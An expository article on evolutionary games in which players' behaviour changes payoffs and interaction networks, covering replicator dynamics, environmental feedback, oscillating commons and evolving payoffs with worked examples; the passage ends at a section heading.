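# Games whose payoffs and interaction networks change with the players' behaviour

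## Fixed games, and the ways behaviour can change them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A model has players, the strategies open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under each combination of strategies. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price established in 1973, studies how the mix of strategies in a population changes over time. Each player carries a strategy, rather than reasoning its way to the best move, and collects payoffs from encounters with others. Strategies with high payoffs spread, either because their carriers leave more offspring or because other players copy them.

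Most models of this kind keep the payoffs and the pattern of who meets whom fixed while strategies spread. Real groups often change both. For example, among herders who graze cattle on a shared pasture, cooperators give up some profit by keeping their herds small so that others have grass, while defectors put out as many animals as they can. Past grazing changes how much grass there is, and therefore the profit from adding another cow. This effect of past behaviour on payoffs is called rule feedback. The herders also decide with whom they share wells and labour, and they can drop a neighbour who overgrazes. This effect of past behaviour on who interacts with whom is called link feedback. A game with both is a multiadaptive game. This section starts with the fixed case because the effect of either feedback can be seen only by comparison with it.

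### Four games from four numbers

When two players meet and each either cooperates or defects, there are four possible payoffs. Each entry below is the payoff to the player whose choice labels the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Two comparisons distinguish the games. Comparing R with T shows whether cooperating or defecting gives the higher payoff when the partner cooperates, and comparing S with P shows which does when the partner defects. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009), a review of models in which something evolves alongside strategies, gives the standard orderings.

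| Game | Order of payoffs | R | S | T | P | Result when everyone meets everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | All defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Two-thirds cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | All cooperate |

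In the prisoner's dilemma, the hard case for cooperation, defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3. These are the payoffs used in *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks* (Ebel and Bornholdt, 2002). The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck on either side of a drift. Getting home is worth 4 to each, and clearing the road costs 2, which they split if both shovel. A driver does better to shovel if the partner stays in the car (2 against 0) and to stay in the car if the partner shovels (4 against 3), so the best reply is the opposite of what the partner does. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to do the same as the partner. In the harmony game, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so there is no dilemma.

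The game two herders face depends on the state of their pasture. If the grass is close to ruin, one herder's restraint may save enough of it to leave that herder better off even if the other keeps grazing freely, and the game is a snowdrift game. If the grass is lush, the same restraint may gain the herder nothing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Herders who graze down a lush pasture can therefore change their game from a prisoner's dilemma to a snowdrift game.

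Many simulations simplify the payoffs to R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where b is larger than 1. The temptation b alone then determines how hard cooperation is. Researchers call this version the weak prisoner's dilemma because P equals S, whereas the standard game requires P to be larger than S.

### When everyone meets everyone

In a well-mixed population everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the cooperator density, the fraction of players who cooperate. A cooperator then earns f_C = Rx + S(1 − x) on average, and a defector earns f_D = Tx + P(1 − x). The replicator equation lets each strategy spread at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. With two strategies it reduces to

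dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when either strategy is missing, and the equation contains no mutation, so a strategy that has died out does not return. Otherwise, the sign of f_C − f_D determines whether x rises or falls. With the snowdrift numbers, f_C = 2 + x and f_D = 4x, which are equal at x = 2/3. Cooperators earn more below that point and less above it, so the population returns to two-thirds from either side. With the stag hunt numbers, f_C = 4x and f_D = 2 + x, which are also equal at 2/3, but cooperators now earn less below that point and more above it. A population that starts with 70 per cent cooperators goes to full cooperation, and one that starts with 60 per cent goes to none. This is called bistability, meaning that there are two stable outcomes and the starting point determines which one the population reaches.

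For the prisoner's dilemma the simplest version is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. (Here b is the benefit, not the temptation of the weak prisoner's dilemma.) The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, and for these Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, write the equation as

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The benefit b cancels out because cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often and so receive the same help. Their payoffs differ only by the cost c, so defection takes over however large b is. If c = 1, the share of cooperators, x, falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about 4.4 units of time, and the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls in proportion.

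### Players on a network

Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that real populations are finite and that friends or neighbours meet more often than strangers. In a game on a network, each player occupies a node, plays only with the players it is linked to, and adds up the payoffs. A player's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a player with very many links. The model also needs an update rule, which sets whose strategy a player copies and when.

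A popular rule comes from Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998). Player i picks a neighbour j at random, compares j's total payoff u_j with its own u_i, and copies j's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(u_j − u_i)]).

A player copies a neighbour with an equal payoff half the time. With β = 1, a neighbour who is ahead by 1 is copied 73 per cent of the time, and one who is behind by 1 is copied 27 per cent of the time. A large β makes players copy almost only those who do better, while a β near zero brings the probability close to one half whatever the payoffs. Perc and Szolnoki warn that the formula works unevenly across players with different degrees. Hubs add up payoffs over many links, so the same β amounts to much less noise for them than for players with few links.

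Szabó and Tőke ran the weak prisoner's dilemma with this rule on a grid where each player also played against itself. At β = 2, cooperators took over the whole grid while the temptation stayed below about 1.27, coexisted with defectors up to about 1.66, and died out above that. With less noise (β = 10), they survived up to about 1.85. In a well-mixed population, they die out at any temptation above 1. All-cooperate and all-defect were both absorbing states, which the model cannot leave, because players can only copy strategies that someone still uses.

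An exact condition is harder to get, since clusters of cooperators on a network break up into countless shapes. In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a good approximation for the donation game. They assumed weak selection: the game makes only a small contribution to a player's fitness, most of which comes from other things. They also assumed "death–birth" updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. By their definition, selection favours cooperation if one cooperator in a population of N has a better than 1/N chance that its descendants take over, 1/N being the chance of a mutant with no effect on fitness. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, that happens when

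b/c > k.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for the empty place, clustering gives the cooperator, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has, which is worth b. The cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, or ck in all, so it does better if b exceeds ck. If a herder has four neighbours and loses 1 by helping each of them, help must be worth more than 4 for the herder to do better. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500. The condition looked necessary but not quite sufficient, and it fitted better in the larger population.

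This condition depends heavily on the update rule. If a player reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, at any ratio of b to c. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, found this dependence troubling because natural populations don't strictly follow either order of birth and death. The order matters because it affects where fitness enters the process. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) compares four update rules on networks in which the weights of each player's links add up to the same total. Network structure can help cooperators when one player is picked at random and selection among that player's neighbours then depends on fitness. If selection across the whole population depends on fitness and the neighbour is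 picked at random, the condition for success is the same as in a well-mixed population.

The copying formula above is one of the update rules unfavourable to cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that under weak selection it gives the same dynamics as reproduction followed by random replacement, so the rule b/c > k does not apply to simulations that use it. This does not conflict with the survival of cooperators on Szabó and Tőke's grid, where selection was much stronger, the lattice was full of short loops, and each player also played against itself.

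Ohtsuki and Nowak also found that, under weak selection, a network where everyone has the same degree is equivalent to a change in the payoff matrix. For a prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, on a network of degree 3 with death–birth updating, their formula adds 2 to S and subtracts 2 from T. The result is a snowdrift game, in which cooperators settle at half the population. On the same network, a prisoner's dilemma with R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperation spreads only if cooperators start above 5/7 of the population. The network can therefore matter as much as the payoffs, even when both are fixed.

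### Four questions about feedback

Models in which behaviour changes the game differ in four main respects: what changes, in which direction, over what scope, and how fast.

Behaviour may change the payoffs, the links or both. Perc and Szolnoki classify models of changing links by what triggers the change. A link's lifetime may depend on the strategies of the two players it connects, as when a link between two defectors breaks sooner than one between two cooperators. A player may compare payoffs and drop a partner only if it expects to find a better one. Copying may also trigger the change, so that a player who adopts a new strategy loses all its old links except the one to the player it copied. Perc and Szolnoki caution that cooperation will unsurprisingly succeed if a modeller lets cooperators link only with cooperators, and that defectors should be given the same ability to choose partners.

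Feedback is balancing if more cooperation makes defection more rewarding, which pushes cooperation back down. For example, when herders hold back, the grass thickens and an extra cow becomes more profitable. Feedback is reinforcing if more cooperation makes further cooperation more rewarding, for instance if herders who hold back can together afford a well that only they may use. Suppose the advantage of cooperating, f_C − f_D, equals 1 − 2x. Cooperation then settles at one half. If the advantage is instead 2x − 1, one half becomes a threshold, above which everyone ends up cooperating and below which everyone ends up defecting. These are the patterns of the snowdrift and the stag hunt, and a fixed matrix can produce both, because the mix of opponents shifts as x changes. Under rule feedback, the entries R, S, T and P also change.

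A payoff matrix that changes with the players' behaviour can produce outcomes that no fixed matrix of the same type allows. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Latora, 2025) describes stable cooperation that standard fixed-game dynamics would rule out. This cooperation arises even when the feedback is linear and immediate.

The scope of a feedback is how much of the population it reaches. Every herder on one common faces the same grass, so the feedback covers the whole population. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) gives an example from public goods games, where players contribute to a shared pot and the severity of punishment changes with the proportion of cooperators. Feedback can also stay within a neighbourhood, as when each patch of grass depends only on the herders beside it, or within a single pair. *Evolutionary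 games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) attaches a balancing feedback to individual links, and in stochastic games the play of one group or pair can move it from one payoff matrix to another. Incentives differ a good deal with scope. A herder who overgrazes a common shared by a thousand equal herders bears about a thousandth of the damage, while two herders who share a private field divide the damage between them.

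Relative speed is how fast payoffs or links change compared with strategies. If links change very slowly, strategies reach the outcome they would reach on a fixed network long before the changes in the network matter. If payoffs respond at once, they are a function of x, and a well-mixed model remains one equation in one unknown. The population can then settle or tip, but it cannot cycle, because x would have to both rise and fall through the same value, and the equation allows only one direction at each value. Cycles need payoffs that also depend on past behaviour, as when grass takes seasons to regrow. Herders then keep adding cattle for a while after the pasture has begun to fail, and keep holding back for a while after it has recovered. In Latora's model, too, delay can destabilise the equilibria and set off sustained oscillations.

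### How the two feedbacks came together

The work on networks goes back to a spatial game that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. They put unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid, kept the payoffs and links fixed, and let each player adopt the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, itself included. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma without memory, reputation or punishment, but cooperators survived for some values of the temptation to defect by forming clusters in which they mostly met each other.

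Models in which players could change their links began to appear around 2000. *Modeling Complex Systems with Adaptive Networks* (Sayama, Pestov and colleagues, 2013) lists three early works from that year, among them a study by Brian Skyrms and Robin Pemantle of several coordination and cooperation games. *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2001) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector with a better-off neighbour could break its links to other defectors and draw new partners at random. With 10,000 players, eight links each on average and a temptation payoff of 1.75, a fixed network ended with 3 per cent cooperators and an adaptive one with 98 per cent. Some of the defectors that drew new partners became linked to a prosperous cooperator and copied its strategy. The result required a large initial share of cooperators (the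 simulations began with 60 per cent), and the few remaining defectors were on average richer than the cooperators they exploited. A year later, Ebel and Bornholdt let every player, whatever its strategy, swap its worst partner for a better one. Their populations settled into a "network Nash equilibrium", in which nobody can gain by changing either strategy or partners.

Research on changing payoffs began separately from research on changing networks. In 2002 Masahito Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono studied a spatial prisoner's dilemma in which the entries of the payoff matrix depended on the state of the population. For some years the two lines of work had little to do with each other. The main headings of Perc and Szolnoki's 2010 review were links, population growth, the ability to pass on a strategy, mobility and age, while changing payoff matrices had no heading of their own.

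In *Emergent Hierarchical Structures in Multiadaptive Games* (2010, in print 2011), Lee, Holme and Wu combined Tomochi and Kono's population-dependent payoffs with the movable links of adaptive-network models, so that the same players' behaviour changed both the payoffs and the links at once.

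## Equations for a population that changes its own payoffs

Rule feedback is easiest to study by itself in a well-mixed population, which has no links to keep track of. The usual model adds one variable, n, to the replicator equation to represent the state of a shared environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). For herders on a common, n measures how much grass there is.

### A pasture that the herders change

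The model has two payoff matrices, A₀ for a depleted environment and A₁ for a rich one. In between, players receive a weighted average of the two:

Π(n) = (1 − n)A₀ + nA₁.

For example, if a lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 on a bare pasture and 0 on a lush one, it earns 0.5 when n = 1/2. The replicator equation needs only the differences between payoffs, so it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x, n), where

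g(x, n) = (1 − n)[(R₀ − T₀)x + (S₀ − P₀)(1 − x)] − n[(T₁ − R₁)x + (P₁ − S₁)(1 − x)].

Here g is the advantage of cooperating, f_C − f_D. The first square bracket is the gain from cooperating in a depleted environment, and the second is the gain from defecting in a rich one.

The model also needs an equation for n. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, used one that amounts to

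dn/dt = εn(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x)).

Cooperators improve the environment at rate θ, defectors degrade it at rate 1, and ε is the speed of the environment relative to that of strategies. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. The environment improves whenever the fraction of cooperators, x, is above 1/(1 + θ). If θ = 2, one cooperator repairs as much as two defectors destroy, so the environment improves when more than a third of the population cooperates.

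Weitz and colleagues first used the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 for the rich environment, and swapped the payoffs of cooperators and defectors for the depleted one. The advantage of cooperating is then (1 + x)(1 − 2n), which is positive when n is below one half and negative when it is above. When there are few cooperators and little grass, cooperating has the higher payoff, so cooperators multiply and the grass recovers. Defecting then has the higher payoff, so defectors take over and deplete the grass, and the cycle repeats.

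With these payoffs the swings neither grow nor shrink. Weitz and colleagues prove that a certain quantity, here x(1 − x)[n(1 − n)]^(1/ε)/(1 + x)², stays constant along each path. Each path is therefore a closed loop around the point x = 1/3, n = 1/2, and the starting point determines the size of the loop.

### When the swings grow and when they die out

This balance requires the two matrices to be exact mirror images. In general, the outcome depends on the level of n at which a lone cooperator gets the same payoff as the defectors around it, and the level at which a lone defector gets the same payoff as the cooperators around it.

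In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, a lone cooperator gains while n is below 1/2 and a lone defector gains once n is above 3/4. Between those levels the game is a stag hunt, so whichever strategy is common does better. Cooperators go on cooperating until the pasture is very rich, and defectors go on defecting until it is very poor. Each swing overshoots, and the oscillations grow. In another example, a lone defector gains once n is above 1/3 and a lone cooperator gains while n is below about 0.49. The game in between is a snowdrift game, which favours whichever strategy is rare. With θ = 2, the population spirals in to a steady state with a third of the players cooperating and n at about 0.40. The oscillations grow when

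(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

The growing oscillations approach a heteroclinic cycle, which is a loop joining several unstable resting states. Here those states are the four corners: cooperators with rich pasture, defectors with rich pasture, defectors with bare pasture, and cooperators with bare pasture. The population comes closer to each corner on every round and stays there longer. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. In the equations, cooperators can recover from any share above zero. In a finite population without mutation, they could easily die out during one of the long periods when almost everyone defects, and the cycle would end.

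In the cases so far, cooperating has had the higher payoff on a bare pasture. If defecting has the higher payoff there as well as on a rich pasture, the population ends with no cooperators and no grass. The same happens if the game on a bare pasture is a stag hunt, even when nearly everyone cooperates at the start. The cooperators restore the grass, but defectors then spread and strip it. By then, a lone cooperator does worse than the defectors.

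If the game on a bare pasture is a snowdrift game, whether the grass recovers depends on how many cooperators the game supports. With the snowdrift payoffs of the previous section, two-thirds of the herders cooperate on bare ground. If θ = 2, recovery needs only a third of the herders to cooperate, so the grass grows back. Cooperation then falls to one third, because some herders defect once the grass is good. If θ = 1/4, recovery needs 80 per cent to cooperate, so the pasture stays bare. Weitz and colleagues conclude that avoiding the tragedy requires S₀ > P₀, which means that a herder on a depleted pasture must gain by cooperating when everyone else defects. The θ = 1/4 case meets this condition and still fails to recover, so the condition is not sufficient.

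The relative speed ε does not affect these outcomes. Weitz and colleagues varied it a hundredfold and found that the path changed shape but led to the same outcome.

How players interact and copy one another can matter more. On networks where everyone has k neighbours, *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (2025) finds that the closed loops of the symmetric model depend on k as well as on the payoffs. A different imitation rule can also produce a stable limit cycle, a loop of fixed size that nearby paths approach from both sides. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) reports one when the interior equilibrium and the loop through the corners both repel the population, so it circles between them. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes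 that most studies until then had used the replicator equation and had rarely reported limit cycles.

### Resources that regrow or decay without help

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the pasture has no growth of its own. With θ = 2, a population held at 40 per cent cooperators would restore it completely, and one held at 30 per cent would ruin it completely. Fish stocks and grass, however, regrow by themselves, and pollution breaks down. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, modelled both cases. For a renewing resource with stock m,

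dm/dt = rm(1 − m/k) − qm[e_L x + e_H(1 − x)],

where r is the growth rate, k is the largest stock the environment can support, and q is the efficiency of harvesting. Cooperators harvest with low effort e_L and defectors with high effort e_H. For a decaying resource such as a pollutant,

dm/dt = −αm + e_L x + e_H(1 − x),

where α is the rate of decay and e_L and e_H are now emissions.

Tilman and colleagues then rescale m so that n = 1 is the level the environment reaches if everyone cooperates and n = 0 is the level it reaches if everyone defects. For the pollutant, this gives

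dn/dt = εα(x − n).

The equation for the renewing resource has the same factor, x − n, multiplied by a positive rate that varies with n. In both cases, if cooperators are held at 40 per cent of the population, the environment moves to n = 0.4 and stays there.

Relative speed therefore matters. In *Supplementary Information for “Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks”*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay trace the difference to how the environment responds to a small disturbance. In Weitz and colleagues' model, x alone determines whether n rises or falls, so nothing in the environment corrects a disturbance in n. A renewing or decaying resource moves back towards x, which damps the oscillations, and a faster environment damps them more.

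Tilman and colleagues also built a model that connects the two cases. Each part of the environment tips from bad to good at its own level of cooperation, and these levels are spread evenly over a range of width a. If a = 0, every part tips at once, which is Weitz and colleagues' model. If a is positive, speed matters. In one example with a = 0.3, the population settled when ε was 2 and cycled when ε was 1/2. The finding that speed makes no difference therefore holds only when a = 0, a condition few real resources are likely to meet.

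A public goods game in Wang and Fu's *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2020) gives a similar result. An organiser raises the return on cooperators' contributions when cooperators are earning little in total and lowers it when they are earning a lot. Cooperation settles only if these adjustments are fast enough. For groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.5 for defectors, a multiplier between 1.5 and 3.5 for cooperators, and equal weight on cooperators' and defectors' earnings, Wang and Fu's formula predicts that cooperation settles at one half if the relative speed of adjustment is above 0.6.

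### Gold rushes and environmental movements

Tilman and colleagues show that four payoff differences and relative speed determine what happens in their model. Each payoff difference is a player's gain from switching strategy at one extreme of the system.

| Incentive | Payoff difference | Who gains if it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| To lead a gold rush | T₁ − R₁ | The first defector among cooperators in a rich environment |
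| To follow a gold rush | P₁ − S₁ | A player who joins the defectors in a rich environment |
| To lead an environmental movement | S₀ − P₀ | The first cooperator among defectors in a poor environment |
| To follow an environmental movement | R₀ − T₀ | A player who joins the cooperators in a poor environment |

If both incentives to lead are negative, nobody gains by being the first to change. The population is then bistable at any speed, and its starting state determines whether it ends with all cooperators and a rich environment or all defectors and a poor one.

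If both incentives to lead are positive, neither of those states is stable, and the population either settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors or cycles. For cycles, both incentives to follow must be positive as well, and their product must exceed the product of the incentives to lead:

(P₁ − S₁)(R₀ − T₀) > (T₁ − R₁)(S₀ − P₀).

This is Weitz and colleagues' condition for growing oscillations, rearranged. Tilman and colleagues add that the environment must also change more slowly than a critical speed. Otherwise, cooperators and defectors coexist in a stable mix.

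If only one incentive to lead is positive, the environment's speed can have less obvious effects. In one example, the first defector in a rich environment loses slightly (T₁ − R₁ = −1/8), so full cooperation is always stable. When the environment changes quickly, a mix of cooperators and defectors is also stable, and many starting points lead to it. At intermediate speeds, a limit cycle replaces the mix. At still slower speeds, the cycle disappears and every starting point with both strategies present leads to full cooperation. Slowing the environment can therefore help cooperators, provided full cooperation is already stable.

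The conditions also rule out cycles in the simplest harvesting model, in which boats might be expected to overfish until the stock falls, then hold back until it recovers. A boat's profit in this model depends on the stock and on its own effort, but not directly on how many other boats fish hard. Leading and following are then equally profitable, so the two products are equal, and low-effort and high-effort boats settle at a stable mix. Tilman and colleagues also found no cycles when they let the price fall as the catch rose, because the price affects everyone in the same way. Cycles did appear when a fishing method became more efficient as more people used it, which gives an extra reward for following.

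They expect, from general ecology rather than measurements, that grasses and legumes meet the conditions for cycles. Legumes add nitrogen to the soil, which favours grasses, and an established species usually spreads more easily than a new one can establish itself.

### A worked example

The following payoffs and arithmetic are an added illustration and do not come from Tilman and colleagues. Let both incentives to lead be 1 and both incentives to follow be 3, so that T₁ − R₁ = S₀ − P₀ = 1 and P₁ − S₁ = R₀ − T₀ = 3. Let the environment follow cooperation at speed s. The formula for g then simplifies to 1 + 2x − 4n, and the model is

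dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + 2x − 4n),

dn/dt = s(x − n).

At an equilibrium with both strategies present, n = x and 1 + 2x − 4n = 0. The only solution is x = n = 1/2.

Whether the population stays there depends on what happens after a small disturbance. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. At the equilibrium it is

| | Effect of x | Effect of n |
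|---|---|---|
| On dx/dt | 0.5 | −1 |
| On dn/dt | s | −s |

The top row comes from multiplying x(1 − x) = 1/4 by the coefficients 2 and −4. An equilibrium of two equations is stable if the trace (the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right) is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace is 0.5 − s, and the determinant is 0.5 × (−s) − (−1) × s = 0.5s, which is always positive. The equilibrium is therefore stable when s is above 0.5 and unstable when s is below it. A formula in Tilman and colleagues' supplement gives the same threshold.

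At s = 1, a small disturbance circles the equilibrium about once every 9.5 units of time and shrinks to 9 per cent of its previous size with each circuit. At s = 0.25, each circuit takes about 19 units and the disturbance grows roughly elevenfold. The growth must eventually stop because x and n have to stay between 0 and 1. The all-cooperate and all-defect states are also unstable, so the population keeps cycling.

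If the environment responds instantly, n equals x and the advantage of cooperating is 1 − 2x. This is the earlier example of balancing feedback, which holds cooperation at one half. If the environment stays frozen at n = 1/2, the advantage is 2x − 1, the earlier example of reinforcing feedback, which drives cooperation away from one half. At speeds in between, the reinforcing effect of players' choices is immediate, but the balancing effect of the environment is delayed. Below the threshold speed, the balancing effect comes too late to stop the population from overshooting.

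### Payoffs that respond to cooperation directly

Social norms and market incentives can change without any stock of grass or fish. In the model of Latora and colleagues, the level of cooperation itself sets the weights on the two matrices. The game at time t is

G(t) = [1 − x(t − τ)]G₁ + x(t − τ)G₂,

where τ is the delay before payoffs respond.

When G₂ is a prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation strengthens the incentive to defect. In one example, G₁ is a harmony game with R − T = 0.75 and S − P = 0.40, and G₂ has T − R = P − S = 1. Without delay, cooperation settles at about 34 per cent. At that point R − T is about 0.15 and P − S is about 0.08, so the game is a stag hunt. In a fixed stag hunt with those payoffs, 34 per cent would be the unstable threshold between full cooperation and full defection. With feedback, a rise in cooperation also moves the game towards the prisoner's dilemma,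 which pushes cooperation back down. Latora and colleagues call such cases chimera games, because the mix is stable in a game where no mix would be stable if the payoffs stayed fixed.

A delay leaves the equilibrium where it is but can make it unstable. In this example, cooperation returns to 34 per cent if the delay is shorter than about 4.2 time units. With a longer delay, the population reacts to incentives that reflect an outdated level of cooperation, and cooperation oscillates indefinitely. When G₂ is instead a harmony game, the feedback is reinforcing. The population ends with all cooperators or all defectors, and a delay produces no cycles.

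A fixed delay destabilises a population more than gradual adjustment of the environment does. Suppose the advantage of cooperating is 1 − 2n. If n follows the level of cooperation x through dn/dt = s(x − n), the trace at the equilibrium is −s, so the population settles however fast n adjusts. If n is instead the level of cooperation τ time units ago, the population oscillates once τ exceeds π. Incentives based on an old report can therefore produce cycles where a gradually recovering resource would not.

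Payoffs need not change in proportion to cooperation. Latora and colleagues also give G₂ a weight of x^λ. When λ is 2, the game stays close to G₁ until cooperation is high, which raises the equilibrium in the example above from 34 to about 62 per cent. For some other pairs of games, this weight creates a second stable outcome, and the population's starting point determines whether it reaches a mix or a single strategy.

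*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* studies immediate feedback in which the payoffs of cooperators and defectors swap completely when cooperation falls to zero, as in Weitz and colleagues' symmetric example. The whole model is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)].

The square bracket is the advantage of cooperating in the ordinary game, and the factor 2x − 1 reverses it when fewer than half the players cooperate. If the ordinary game is a prisoner's dilemma, the bracket is always negative. The share of cooperators then rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above, so any mixed population settles at one half. If the ordinary game is a harmony game, where cooperation would otherwise always spread, one half is a threshold, and a population that starts below it ends with no cooperators.

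The study then tracks the equilibria as the temptation T rises, with R = 3 and S = 1. With P = 0, all-defect is stable throughout. Populations that start with more than half cooperators reach full cooperation when T is below 3. When T is between 3 and 4, they settle at a cooperator share of 1/(T − 2), which is two-thirds at T = 3.5. When T is above 4, populations settle at one half if their initial share of cooperators is above 1/(T − 2), which is 40 per cent at T = 4.5. With P = 2, all-defect is no longer stable, and every mixed population settles at one half once T is above 3.

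P is what two defectors earn in the rich environment and, because of the swap, what a lone cooperator earns from a defector in the ruined one. Raising P therefore helps cooperators when they are rare. The study describes P as punishment and concludes that sufficient punishment suppresses defection, but nobody imposes P as a penalty. The effect results from the swap and is not evidence about sanctions.

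In simulations on a grid of 10,000 players with four neighbours each, the all-defect outcome disappeared for both values of P. With P = 2 and T = 4, however, cooperation settled at about 35 per cent rather than the 50 per cent the equation predicts.

### Payoffs that players inherit

In all these models the whole population faces one payoff matrix. Payoffs can also change separately for each pair, or they can depend on traits that individuals inherit. If payoffs are inherited, selection acts on them as well as on strategies, and the strategies in use affect which payoffs spread.

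*The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) studies this in a donation game that two players repeat indefinitely. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. Repetition lets players retaliate, so cooperation can survive if payoffs are fixed. In simulated populations of 100 with a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, strategies that cooperate with one another soon became common.

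Stewart and Plotkin then let the payoffs mutate too, but a larger benefit b had to come with a larger cost c. In their main example, b = 1.25c + 1.75. Evolution pushed both upwards, and cooperation collapsed. A population of cooperators earns b − c per round, so selection favours mutations that raise this difference. When c rises from 1 to 5, b rises from 3 to 8 and b − c rises from 2 to 3. But the ratio b/c, which determines how well cooperators resist defectors, falls from 3 to 1.6.

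Their exact conditions for resisting invasion become much stricter as b/c falls. Suppose a strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates half the time after being exploited. At b/c = 3, it resists invasion almost regardless of how often it cooperates after mutual defection or after exploiting its partner. At b/c = 1.3, it must cooperate less than 15 per cent of the time in the first case and less than 65 per cent in the second. Few strategies that arise by random mutation meet these conditions, so defecting strategies take over. Average payoffs often fell even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation grew.

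The collapse also occurred under weak selection and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies, but it depended on the trade-off between benefit and cost. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost, and became more common when mutations changed the cost more than they changed the benefit.

*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) reaches the opposite outcome in a model inspired by lions. Two predators attack the same herd, and each either chases the prey openly or stalks it. Chasing is costlier but makes the partner's hunt more likely to succeed, so chasers are the cooperators. The inherited trait is body size, m. A predator can eat an amount m but catches prey of size m³, so a large predator leaves meat that an unsuccessful partner can eat. The paper's formulas give the following payoffs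 at three sizes.

| Body size | R (both chase) | S (chase, partner stalks) | T (stalk, partner chases) | P (both stalk) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.14 | −0.03 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Snowdrift |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.14 | Harmony (borderline) |

At size 0.8, there are no leftovers, and stalking is best whatever the partner does. Selection still favours larger bodies, because bigger predators catch more. Above size 1, predators leave some meat, so a chaser whose own hunt fails can feed on a stalking partner's kill, and chasing becomes the better reply to stalking. Above about 1.41, one kill feeds both predators, and everyone chases. Evolution has removed the dilemma, even though the players have no memory and meet at random.

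The predators follow this path only if they start above a size of about 0.58. Below that, the losses from hunting exceed the gains, and selection makes the predators even smaller. The last step also depends on precise numbers, because stalking and chasing have exactly the same payoff against a chaser in the harmony game. If a stalker with a chasing partner succeeded 43 per cent of the time instead of 42.5, the game would remain a snowdrift game, though with about 98 per cent of the predators chasing. Király and colleagues call the example arbitrary and do not claim that it describes how lions evolved. It shows only that such a path is possible.

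The two models reach opposite results mainly because the inherited trait affects the gain from defecting differently in each, though they also differ in memory and population size. In the donation game, a player gains exactly c by defecting, whether the partner cooperates or defects. Stewart and Plotkin's mutations raise c along with b, so the gain from defecting grows with the reward for cooperating. In the predators' game, growth eventually reduces the gain from stalking, because leftovers compensate a chaser whose hunt fails.

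Stewart and Plotkin tested a similar kind of compensation by adding a second evolving trait that lets an exploited cooperator recover part of the benefit its partner withheld. Cooperation still collapsed at first. The few remaining cooperators then evolved to recover more and more, until the game became a snowdrift game and most players alternated between cooperating and defecting. In both models, the population leaves the prisoner's dilemma once a cooperator with a defecting partner earns more than it would by defecting too.

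## Exact results when each relationship has its own changing game

In this section's models, each pair or small group of players has its own game, like a field that only two herders share, and that game changes with what those players do. Several of these models have exact solutions, and in some of them cooperation can spread even though defection gives a higher payoff in every round.

### Is a changing game only a larger fixed game?

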